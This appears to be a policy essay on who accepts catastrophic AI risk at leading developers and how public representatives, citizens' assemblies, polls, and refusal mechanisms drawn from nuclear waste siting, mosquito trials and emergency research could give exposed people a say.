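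Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under the version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report every three to six months that explains, among other things, whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Colleagues comment on the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do so too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy.

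Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already create.

Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that the trust can also request a review and must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers publish their opinions but have no vote. They receive the report at about the same time as the board, so they may be commenting on a decision the chief executive has already made.

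The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the final decision, including "accepting any residual risks", to the chief executive or a person they designate. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without them. The board can reverse a decision. OpenAI may consult outside experts but doesn't have to, and the same is true under its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules.

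These arrangements may soon change, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the older framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It is also unclear who now does the groundwork. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

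Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cyber capability, the framework's top rating, which no earlier model had received. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, a model with this rating can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If the 2025 rules still applied, one executive could accept the remaining risk on behalf of everyone who owns a computer network.

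Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is vaguer. Once a model reaches a worrying level of capability, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, can release it only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. That function is probably the laboratory's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's new governance section thin and notes that it relies on internal judgment.

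| Company | Who accepts the remaining risk | Who advises | Must an outsider agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the trust if marginal risk is central | Internal experts, usually some outsiders | No, unless one counts the trust |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designee, whom the board can reverse | Safety Advisory Group, outside experts if asked | No |
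| Google DeepMind | Probably the Launch Review forum | Internal experts, outside experts as needed | No |

Anthropic does not claim this is ideal, and writes that third parties overseeing all the leading developers should probably decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

All three companies can also take their rivals' models into account when they judge a risk. Suppose five companies each release a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. Each can truthfully say that the other four create most of the danger, but the public faces all five risks, a total of about one in 200. A representative of the public would want to discuss that total, which no single chief executive can do much to reduce.

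### What equal rank means opposite a chief executive

Sam Altman recently said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. In MIL-STD-882E's terms, Altman is acting as a risk acceptance authority with no user representative whose concurrence he needs.

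A chief executive has no rank outside the company, so an AI rule cannot require a representative of equal rank, as a military rule can. It could still spare people from having to refuse their superiors by requiring a representative whom the chief executive cannot appoint, dismiss, overrule or withhold information from. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would fail this test simply because the chief executive appoints its members, however frank they are.

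The representative also needs comparable resources. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A part-time volunteer with no staff would be equal to its chief executive in rank but not in practice.

In the military, the required rank rises with the risk, and this part of the rule could carry over to AI fairly easily. If a hospital's operations director accepts the risk of an AI booking agent, the chair of a patients' council might be a suitable counterpart. The developer's chief executive accepts the risk of the model underneath the agent, and the public's representative at that level might have to be a national official or someone with a mandate from several countries.

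### Five tests for a representative

People exposed to the risk could reasonably want a representative who has equal authority, shares their exposure, is independent of the developer, answers to them and can judge the evidence.

Asking whether a representative shares the public's exposure is most useful when the harm falls unevenly. A hospital executive with private insurance, for example, will never wait in the queue that the booking agent manages. The test helps less with a risk like extinction, because Altman would die too if a model killed everyone, and people still complain about who decides.

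Independence covers money, careers and access to information. To be answerable, a representative has to explain decisions to the exposed people, who need a way to replace a representative they distrust. To judge the evidence, a representative needs the full hazard record and advisers who can explain it, but not an engineering degree, since a general can concur without one. Relying on that record and those advisers can conflict with independence, because many of the people who understand advanced models best have worked for the companies that build them.

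| Candidate | Shares the exposure | Independent of the developer | Answerable to those exposed | Able to judge the evidence | Equal in authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Partly | Mostly | Indirectly | Yes, with enough staff | Only if the law lets it block a release |
| Legislature | Partly | Mostly | Yes, to its own voters | Weakly | Yes, within its own country |
| Worker representatives | Yes, for risks at work | Partly | Only to fellow workers | Partly | Only with bargaining rights |
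| Outside evaluators | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Company trust or board | Partly | Trust mostly, board no | No | Partly | Yes, where it must approve |
| Citizens' assembly chosen by lot | Yes | Yes, if the developer neither funds nor briefs it | Weakly | After a good briefing | Only if someone grants it |

These ratings are judgments, and a particular regulator or union could do better or worse than its rating. A regulator may be independent of the companies but still depend on a government that wants faster AI. Kornbluh notes that the US government's AI testing center has changed its name twice and is still inside the Commerce Department, whose job is largely to promote American business. Pending bills could expand the center's powers.

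Legislators are the most accountable candidates to speak for the public, because voters can remove them. But a legislature may take a year to pass a bill, while companies release new models every few weeks. People abroad also can't vote in its elections.

Worker representatives make most sense inside an organization that uses AI. The hospital's nurses know which booking errors hurt people, and their union could bargain over the agent, though it has no mandate from the patients. Landemore and Tang (2026) report in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies have urged the US government to back an international slowdown. But Kornbluh reports that Anthropic's stock market debut left hundreds of its staff with more than $100 million each. Employees with that much at stake might still speak up for the public, but it would be unwise to rely on them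 to do so.

Outside evaluators are the best judges of evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI chose four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These assessors could tell a representative how likely a mishap is, but their expertise gives them no special right to decide whether the public should accept that likelihood.

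Anthropic's trust comes closest to a user representative at any of the three companies. Its approval is required in marginal-risk cases, and its members do not profit from a release. However, the public does not choose the trustees and cannot remove them, and an ordinary Risk Report does not require their vote, even if it describes a grave risk.

No candidate passes every test, so a workable rule would probably combine several candidates. Evaluators could establish the facts for a body with a better claim to speak for the public, and a law could require that body's agreement.

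### Landemore and Tang's assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, want that body to be a citizens' assembly. Its members would be ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence and discuss it before reaching a view. Landemore and Tang had already argued for random selection in a June 2023 article with Andrew Sorota, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*.

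Landemore and Tang's September 2026 proposal responds to an agreement among rivals. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower improvement of AI models and promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman made the same promise within hours, and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei. Landemore and Tang argue that this agreement will not stop the race, because each company fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

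They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay in position. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay will go after the hare.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two AI companies each gain 4 if both slow down, 3 from racing whatever the other does, and nothing from slowing down alone. A company that sees a 60 percent chance that its rival will slow down expects 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 from doing the same, so it races. If it becomes 80 percent confident, it expects 3.2 and slows down. Each company will slow down without being forced if it is more than 75 percent confident that the other will too.

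Landemore and Tang conclude that a slowdown needs verification and a witness whom every party believes. Evaluators can do part of the verification, but AI companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply, which will hardly reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. The witness would be an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. The proposal relies on assurance instead of coercion, so the assembly's power would depend on the parties believing it.

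In a related Noema essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore writes that people would ideally meet in person in as many countries as possible, and the process would end in a global assembly, preferably combined with local referendums. She concedes that there may not be enough time for this.

The argument's weakest step is the claim that this is a stag hunt. If racing against a slower rival were worth 5 instead of 3, a company would race even if it were certain its rival would slow down, and no witness could change its mind. President Trump seems to see the contest that way. Hendrix quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead could ruin everyone, including the leader. They are right if the danger is large enough, but a witness would help only if the governments already believed that it was.

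The assembly would also struggle to stay independent of governments. A Chinese member who criticized China's AI program could face consequences at home, and the US government would know that. The assembly could not inspect a data center itself, so it would depend on evaluators whom both governments let in.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects that much of the research on AI and democracy concentrates on random selection and deliberation, and notes that AI companies have funded some of that research. A company that pays for an assembly can influence what it discusses, even if nobody tells the members what to think.

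Whoever briefs the members has influence too. Under a rival American proposal, Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, a representative council of 100 people would serve two-year terms. They would first spend three months learning about AI from materials compiled by experts in government and industry. They would then select three "constitutions", documents setting out how an AI model should behave, from a pool that includes the companies' own. The long briefing is a good answer to doubts about the members' competence, but industry would help write both the briefing materials and the constitutions they choose from.

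Speed may be the hardest problem with using an assembly as a user representative, because it cannot reconvene for every release. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests giving assemblies slower work, such as setting limits in advance for officials who must act quickly, and later reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately. Under a concurrence rule, the assembly could decide which risks are never acceptable and which are acceptable only under certain conditions. A full-time representative would then apply those decisions to each model and report back to the assembly.

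### Assemblies that have already met

Governments have plenty of experience with assemblies on other subjects. The OECD had counted almost 600 by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *AI Governance*. Assemblies can also bring together people from several countries. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favor of choosing AI's overseers by lot, counts ten European Citizens' Panels with about 2,000 members in total.

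Organizers have less experience consulting the public about AI, and they have mostly asked about its use, not whether to accept a catastrophic risk. In 2019, two British citizens' juries, each with 18 people, spent five days weighing the accuracy of AI systems against the ability to explain their decisions. The jurors favored accuracy for medical decisions such as diagnosing a stroke, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in hiring and criminal justice. The UK's data protection regulator used the results in its guidance on explaining AI decisions. The jurors were evidently able to weigh a technical trade-off case by case.

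In 2023 Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll of more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Deliberative polls survey people before and after they discuss an issue in small groups with access to experts. After the discussions, majorities in each country were willing to let chatbots draw on past conversations, provided users knew about it. Meta had commissioned the poll and was free to ignore the results.

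The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules and later added one principle from the project, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its commercial models. The process was closer to a survey than an assembly because participants voted online without deliberating together.

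Taiwan has gone furthest in turning deliberation into law. In 2024, while Tang was digital minister, the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers and invited about 450 respondents to an online discussion of scam advertisements, many of which used AI-generated likenesses of celebrities. Within months, Taiwan passed a law that made platforms responsible for checking who pays for such ads. The government had wanted an answer and could act on it, and an assembly that told an American company to delay a model would lack both advantages.

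Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression, which dealt with the internet more broadly, called for a digital regulator and for transparency in algorithmic decisions. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, the essay series that describes the assemblies, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam found that online platforms for public participation can attract many people without giving them any real influence if no institution has committed to respond.

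### What opinion polls can add

Polls are much faster and cheaper than assemblies, and in 2026 they all pointed the same way. The five national polls that Hendrix compared asked Americans rather different questions:

| Pollster and date (2026) | What it asked | Cautious answers | Among Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 59% too quickly | 54% |
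| CBS News/YouGov, September | Should companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) | 41% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | Should companies stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety, keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) | Not published |
| AP-NORC, September | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast | 54% |
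| The Economist/YouGov, October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly | 59% |

Each poll surveyed about 1,000 to 2,100 people, with a margin of error of 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points. The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were about a week apart and offered similar choices, but their results differ by 22 points, probably in large part because only Quinnipiac mentioned safety. Still, a majority chose caution under every wording, including in the Fox News poll in January, before the summer's break-ins made the news.

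Other polls show that results depend heavily on who asks and what the question combines. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63 percent favored a pause in both AI development and data center construction to allow time for safeguards. Some of them may have been thinking mainly of data centers' effect on their electricity bills. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new group that Alex Bores started after the AI industry opposed his run for Congress. Voters of both parties said that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI, but a statement worded that way is easy to agree with. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

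That low ranking suggests that elections, which bundle all 13 issues together, will show little about what voters think of AI. The majorities for caution still matter, because people can object to a risk while caring more about rent.

A poll can show that a company lacks the agreement it claims to have. An executive who says the world should accept some bad things in return for AI now faces evidence that most Americans want more caution. Polls can also show whether a representative's views resemble those of the people represented, and whether some group, such as patients with rare conditions, sees a risk differently from everyone else.

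But the respondents to these polls were not deciding whether to accept a particular risk. They did not see a hazard record or learn what safeguards a company planned, and a developer cannot tell from "too fast" whether to release a given model. Someone who answered "slow down" might readily accept a hospital booking agent but refuse a model that can break into power companies. Poll respondents also cannot bargain the way the Marine command did for its gas alarm.

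The same difficulty affects the best-known demand for public agreement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

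This resembles the defense rule because a finding that the technology is safe would not be enough without the public's agreement. But the statement does not define buy-in or name anyone who could declare that the public had given it. If 60 percent of Americans approved in a poll and 60 percent of Indians did not, each side could claim the condition supported its view. Even within one country, a company could keep commissioning polls until a favorable wording produced a majority.

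A deliberative poll on one proposed release would come closer to meeting the statement's demand. The organizers could show the hazard record to a random sample of the public, let them question the developer and its critics, and ask whether they would accept the risk and on what conditions. Someone would still have to act on the results. A representative who agreed to a release that most of the sample had rejected should at least have to explain the decision publicly.

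## Deciding what a refusal does

Suppose the public's representative reads the hazard record for a new AI model and refuses to agree to the model's release. Under MIL-STD-882E, a refusal before fielding stops an official from accepting the risk, but the Air Force's procedure for aircraft already in service lets a commander keep flying them despite a refusal.

Both rules apply to people in uniform. Governments have also set widely different rules for what happens when untrained people refuse a risk. Congress could overturn Nevada's refusal of a nuclear waste site, while towns in Finland and Sweden could block one. Voters in Florida could only advise on a release of genetically modified mosquitoes, and trauma patients in an American trial of a blood substitute had almost no way to refuse.

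### Nevada's refusal of Yucca Mountain

In May 2026, about 99,000 metric tons of spent fuel was stored at American nuclear plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). Some of it has to stay isolated for up to a million years. In 1982 Congress passed a law to find a permanent underground site, and in 1987 it told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain, about 90 miles northwest of Las Vegas.

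Congress gave Nevada a veto that Congress could override, under a procedure in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. Once the president recommended the site, Nevada's governor or legislature had 60 days to send Congress a notice of disapproval, with reasons. Congress then had 90 days of session to pass a resolution approving the site. The site was "disapproved unless" that resolution became law, so Nevada's refusal would stand if Congress did nothing.

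Congress also adopted rules that made it hard to do nothing. A committee chair had to introduce the resolution in the Senate, nobody could amend it, and debate could last no more than ten hours in the Senate and two in the House.

Governor Kenny Guinn sent the notice on 8 April 2002. In the accompanying *Statement of Reasons* (Guinn, 2002), he objected on grounds of science, law and national policy. The House overrode him in May by 306 votes to 117. The Senate voted 60 to 39 in July to take up the resolution and then approved it. The resolution became law on 23 July, ending the refusal after 106 days. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107-200* (2002) is a single sentence that cites Nevada's disapproval and approves the site anyway.

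A 1987 change to the law had made an override more likely. The original law required the president to recommend another site within a year if a state's refusal stood. Congress deleted that requirement, so by 2002 a member who wanted to respect Nevada's refusal had to vote for having no site.

The federal government offered to pay Nevada to give up its right to disapprove. Under an agreement set out in the U.S. Code, the state could have received $10 million a year until the first fuel arrived, or about $5 for each Nevadan, and $20 million a year afterwards. The Las Vegas Sun reported that Guinn told a rally Yucca Mountain was "no bargaining chip". The offer was also a poor one, because the state would have had to give up that right before it knew what the president would recommend.

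The grants that the government had to give Nevada were a more sensible payment. They were for studying the project's likely effects, doing the state's own monitoring and testing, and informing residents. Nevada did not have to support the repository to qualify (U.S. Code). An AI rule could use similar grants to fund the public's representative.

The override did not get the repository built. The Obama administration halted the project, citing the state's opposition, and Congress has appropriated no new money for it since fiscal year 2010. The nuclear regulator's staff later found that the repository would meet all applicable standards, though they advised against authorizing construction until the government settled land and water rights and finished an environmental study. The first Trump administration asked three years in a row for money to revive the licensing, and Congress refused each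 time.

In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to volunteer for nuclear campuses that could include waste disposal. Twenty-six applied, and the department named five finalists in July. *‘Yucca Mountain is dead’* (Torres-Cortez, 2026) reports that Nevada's elected officials welcomed the news. Yucca Mountain is still the only legally authorized candidate, so the state's senators prepared a bill in August to rule it out for good, according to *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026).

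Nevada lost the vote but has so far kept the waste out. One of its senators, Harry Reid, led the Senate majority for eight years, an advantage most exposed groups lack. A repository also needs decades of funding and local cooperation, so its opponents get many chances to stop it. Federal regulators licensed two smaller private storage sites in Texas and New Mexico, and the Supreme Court threw out a ruling against the Texas license in 2025, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the developers reportedly won't proceed over the states' objections.

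Nevada's refusal also affected people outside the state. The waste stayed near the reactors, and the people who live beside them had an interest in moving it. Congress was the only body in the procedure that represented both these residents and Nevadans, which is the best argument for letting it override a single state.

### Vetoes in Finland and Sweden

Finland began looking for a site in 1983 and eventually chose Olkiluoto, which already had a nuclear power plant. Olkiluoto is in Eurajoki, a municipality on the west coast that had not volunteered for the site investigations. In 1993, Eurajoki's council resolved that nobody should dispose of high-level waste in the municipality.

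The council took seven years to change its mind. In 1995 the municipality, wanting to protect its tax revenue, signed a cooperation agreement with TVO, the power plant's owner, which hoped for smoother local decisions in return. From January 1998 a joint working party met 21 times. Over the same period the municipality negotiated a compensation package with TVO and Posiva, the company set up to dispose of the waste. Posiva agreed to lease an old manor that had served as a home for the elderly and to lend the municipality money for a new home.

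In January 2000 Eurajoki's council approved the repository by 20 votes to 7. It could have vetoed the project, as Posiva's *Selecting the Site* explains. The government approved the repository in December, and Parliament ratified the decision the following May by 159 votes to 3.

It is hard to tell how much the money mattered. In a presentation on the decision, Jalonen (2014) attributed the result to jobs, residents' familiarity with and trust in the power plant, and the absence of a local Green Party. Eurajoki had shown that it could refuse, and Posiva had investigated other sites. But a town that depends on a company's taxes is not entirely free to refuse that company's requests. Residents also could not check the bargaining properly, since researchers got access to the working party's minutes only after a court ruling in 2006.

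Sweden took about as long. Its waste company, SKB, was carrying out feasibility studies in several municipalities by the mid-1990s, according to *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* (2007), a report for the regulator. SKB chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, in 2009 and applied for a permit in 2011. On 13 October 2020 the council voted 38 to 7 in favor, with three abstentions, as NucNet reported in *Municipality approves repository plans paving way for gov't go-ahead* (2020). The government approved the repository in January 2022.

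Östhammar and Oskarshamn, the site of a related plant, could each veto the application, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish government gives go-ahead for used fuel repository*. However, Swedish law lets the government override a municipality's veto on nuclear waste if the project is exceptionally important to the country and no other suitable municipality would take it, though the government never needed to do so.

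The Swedish payments were better designed than Nevada's. In 2009, before SKB chose between the two municipalities, the industry promised them investments worth 1.5 to 2 billion kronor in total, with about three-quarters going to the one that did not get the repository. Neither council could therefore increase its share by offering the better site, although the municipality that got the repository would also get the jobs.

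Most residents seem to have agreed with their council. In a local poll earlier in 2020, 82 percent of respondents favored the plan, according to *Swedish community votes ‘yes’ for a Geological Disposal Facility*, a British government news story. But MKG, an environmental group that scrutinizes nuclear waste plans, objected in *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* that the council had voted before the government asked it to, while scientists were still arguing about the copper canisters that would hold the fuel. MKG has a point about timing. In the armored vehicle example, corrosion in the cut-off sent the program back to the users' representatives, but a council that has already said yes may never get a second vote, even if the canisters turn out worse than it believed.

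The Finnish decision still stands. In October 2026, 43 years after the search began, Posiva received the world's first license to operate a repository for spent fuel (World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026).

A real veto may be part of why Eurajoki and Östhammar were more willing to agree than Nevada, because people could trust that a no would count. But Eurajoki and Östhammar had also lived with reactors for decades, while Nevada had no nuclear power plant and would have been taking other states' waste. Both councils spoke only for the people living there at the time, although the waste will be dangerous for thousands of generations.

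### Two ballots in the Florida Keys

In August 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a trial of genetically modified mosquitoes in Key Haven, a small neighborhood in the Florida Keys. The British company Oxitec had bred males that pass on a fatal gene when they mate with wild females. The offspring die young, which shrinks the population of a species that spreads Zika. Oxitec had reported reductions of 90 percent or more in earlier experiments.

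Many residents objected, so the local mosquito control district held two nonbinding votes, one in Key Haven and one across Monroe County (O'Neill Institute, *Genetically modified mosquitoes*). On 8 November Key Haven voted against the trial by 65 percent to 35, while the rest of the county voted for it by 58 to 42 (WLRN, 2016).

There is a case for treating either result as the public's answer. Everyone in the county might benefit if the method worked, because Zika spreads between neighborhoods. But Key Haven residents would have had the experimental insects in their gardens, while most yes voters were agreeing to a trial near other people's homes. Adding the two groups' votes together gives a yes because Key Haven is tiny.

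The district's elected board voted 3 to 2 to go ahead, according to Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*. The board's chairman, Phil Goodman, told KFF Health News that he expected the board to find a different site. He also thought Key Haven's voters had been misinformed about the trial's safety. He may have been right, but voters don't have much power if an official can set aside their refusal because he thinks they were misinformed.

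The board moved the trial. In 2021, after new federal and local approval, Oxitec released a newer strain on Cudjoe Key, Ramrod Key and Vaca Key. Residents there had voted only in the countywide vote more than four years earlier, when Oxitec was proposing a different mosquito. Still, Goodman said that only two precincts in the county had opposed the trial, so these neighborhoods had presumably voted yes.

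Key Haven therefore got what it asked for, even though the vote was not binding. Nobody seems to have offered it money, so compensation does not explain the result. It was easy for the board to agree because it had other islands to choose from.

### Patients who cannot be asked

In 1996 the FDA created a "narrow exception" to informed consent for research on emergency patients who can't give it, such as someone bleeding to death after a car crash (*Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent*, FDA, 1996). The current text is 21 CFR 50.24, *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. Researchers may enroll patients without consent if the patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, the patients might benefit directly, and there is no practical way to ask them or to do the research otherwise.

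To partly replace the missing consent, researchers must consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place. They must also tell the public about the trial's risks and expected benefits before it starts, and publish the results afterwards. An institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, decides whether the trial can go ahead. The board must consider what the community said, but it can approve the trial however many people object.

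The best-known test of this rule is the trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute made by Northfield Laboratories. The FDA approved the trial in March 2003 (The Scientist, *Controversial blood trial continues*). Of 720 badly injured patients, half would get PolyHeme in the ambulance, and the rest would get saline there and donated blood once they reached the hospital (UPI, 2006).

The ambulance part was fairly easy to defend, because ambulances rarely carry blood. But patients in the PolyHeme group could stay on the substitute for up to 12 hours, even after they reached a hospital with a full blood bank. According to *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*, a 2026 review, patients arrived after a median of 26 minutes, so for most of those 12 hours a typical patient could have received blood, which doctors already knew worked.

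Kipnis, King and Nelson, researchers who supported waived-consent trials in general, wrote an open letter to the review boards about a "serious ethical flaw" in this one. They argued that the existing treatment was no longer unsatisfactory once a patient was in the hospital, so the exception did not cover withholding it. Some boards had already refused approval for that reason. According to a March 2006 letter from Senator Charles Grassley of the Senate Finance Committee, the federal Office for Human Research Protections agreed that the trial was unethical.

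None of this stopped the trial. A board that refused kept PolyHeme out of its own hospital, but other hospitals kept enrolling patients. By the time the dispute became public, Northfield had enrolled more than 655 of the 720 patients.

Individuals could refuse in advance only by wearing a blue wristband, according to BioEdge's *Trauma Trials Stir Controversy*. Critics said that few people had heard of the trial, and those who hadn't had no reason to wear one. Even someone who knew about the trial would have had to keep the wristband on for years in case of an accident.

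The patients did not get a better treatment in exchange. About 13 percent of those assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with about 10 percent of the others, though the difference could have been due to chance. Patients on PolyHeme went an average of 14.1 hours before their first blood transfusion, compared with 1.5 hours for the others, but this proved little because the trial's rules withheld blood from them for the first 12 hours. The FDA never approved PolyHeme.

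A later review of patients' and the public's views, *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, found that the American rules do not clearly define the purpose of the consultation, and researchers do not have to show that it succeeded. Even a conscientious consultation can reach very few people. For a recent trial of sedatives used before doctors insert a breathing tube, researchers held nine town halls in five regions, and 156 people attended, according to *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice*. They broadly supported the trial, but most of the patients enrolled in it will not have been at a town hall.

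### What the four designs gave people

| Case | Who counted as exposed | Was refusal a real option? | Did money influence the answer? | Did the answer hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | The people of Nevada | Yes, but Congress could override it | No, Nevada turned it down | Not in law, but so far in practice |
| Eurajoki and Östhammar | Current residents | Yes | Probably somewhat, along with jobs and taxes | Yes |
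| Florida Keys | Key Haven and the county, separately | Only as advice | Apparently not | Yes for Key Haven, because the trial moved |
| PolyHeme | Anyone near a participating hospital who might be badly hurt | Barely, for an individual | No | The trial continued despite objections |

### When there is nowhere else to put the risk

The repositories and the mosquitoes had to be put in a particular place, so a community could make itself safer by refusing them. With AI, refusal protects a community only from hazards that arise where people use the system. For example, a hospital that turns down a booking agent protects its patients from being put last by it, and a city that keeps robotaxis off its streets protects its pedestrians from them.

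Other hazards can reach people from wherever the model runs. If France banned a model that can break into computer networks, a criminal in another country could still use it against a French hospital. A town that refuses the data center that would run the model avoids the noise and the strain on its power supply, but the developer can run the same model elsewhere. For hazards like these, a refusal helps only if it binds the developer before release, or before a test that could affect outsiders. It has to come especially early if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run it, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

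An advisory vote loses most of its value when a developer plans a worldwide release. Key Haven's refusal worked because the board could move the trial to another island. A developer that loses the vote can't move the risk away from the people who objected, so it has to cancel the release, change the model or ignore them. The developer could also choose whom to ask. If a model helps most people but makes life much harder for small hospitals with no security staff, a national vote would probably approve it and a vote among those hospitals would not. Holding both votes, as the Florida district did, would at least reveal the disagreement.

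The emergency research rule seems closer to the AI case, because researchers cannot know beforehand who will crash their cars, just as a developer often cannot know whose network an agent will reach. But the rule's exception to consent, like hypothetical consent, does not fit people who can answer. A developer could reasonably copy the rule's duties to disclose the risks beforehand and publish the results, but not its permission to go ahead without agreement.

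Website owners could have an equivalent of the blue wristband, such as a public list of sites that AI testers must block. The list would have the same weakness, since the owner of a little-known wiki would never hear of it. It also wouldn't protect a site from an agent that got past the block.

A binding veto for each community would be the strongest protection, but unanimous consent would be hard to get, as it would be from every neighbor of a plant. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations could block a release and had an independent 99 percent chance of agreeing, all of them would agree only about 14 percent of the time. Posiva and SKB needed only one willing municipality and could look for another if the first refused, whereas a developer would need every country to agree.

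The delay would also be a problem. Spent fuel can stay in storage for seven years while a council decides, but a developer would consider a model obsolete long before then.

Nevada's design is the easiest to adapt within one country. A representative's refusal would block a release unless the legislature voted to approve the release by a deadline, and legislators would answer to voters for the override. The deadline could be shorter than the 90 days of session in Nevada's case. The representative would have to give reasons, as Guinn did, so that the developer could fix the problem and ask again.

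But an override would be more final for AI than it was for Nevada. After Congress overrode the state's objection to Yucca Mountain, Nevada could keep fighting over licenses, land and the annual budget, and it needed to win only one of those fights. A company that wins an override can release its model the same day, without the cooperation of the people who objected.

Nevadans also had members in the Congress that overruled them, which people abroad would not.

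## What AI rules already give the people exposed

Some AI rules already involve the people exposed to risk, mostly through notice or consultation rather than consent. The European Union requires consent only from people who take part in certain AI tests. American agencies have to let the public comment on some of the AI systems they use. In California, a state commission approved robotaxis after hearing San Francisco's objections.

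### Consent to tests in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies many of its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. This legal category covers AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. It is different from the High level in the military's risk table.

Under Article 60, a company may test a high-risk system on real people before selling it. The current text of Article 61, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires "freely-given informed consent" from each participant beforehand. The company must explain the purpose of the test, how long it will last and how to get the system's decisions reversed. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason, and can have their personal data deleted.

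Suppose the hospital's booking agent counted as high-risk and the hospital wanted to test it. A patient could decline to take part and have a clerk make the booking. But that patient would still be waiting for the same specialist as the participants, and would wait longer if the agent wrongly moved a participant up the queue. The Act defines the subjects of a test as the people who participate in it, so a patient who declined would have no further say, and the company that supplies the hospital's gloves would have none at all.

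A national authority must also approve each test, but if it doesn't answer within 30 days, its silence counts as approval unless national law rules that out. The Air Force's interim procedure treats a commander's silence in much the same way. The company must register the test in a database, but only the authorities can read the entry unless the company agrees to publish it. An outsider who suspects that a test has affected them may therefore be unable to look it up.

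Police systems have an exception. If asking for consent would make a test impossible, the company can run the test without consent, provided that the test has no negative effect on the subjects and the company deletes their data afterwards.

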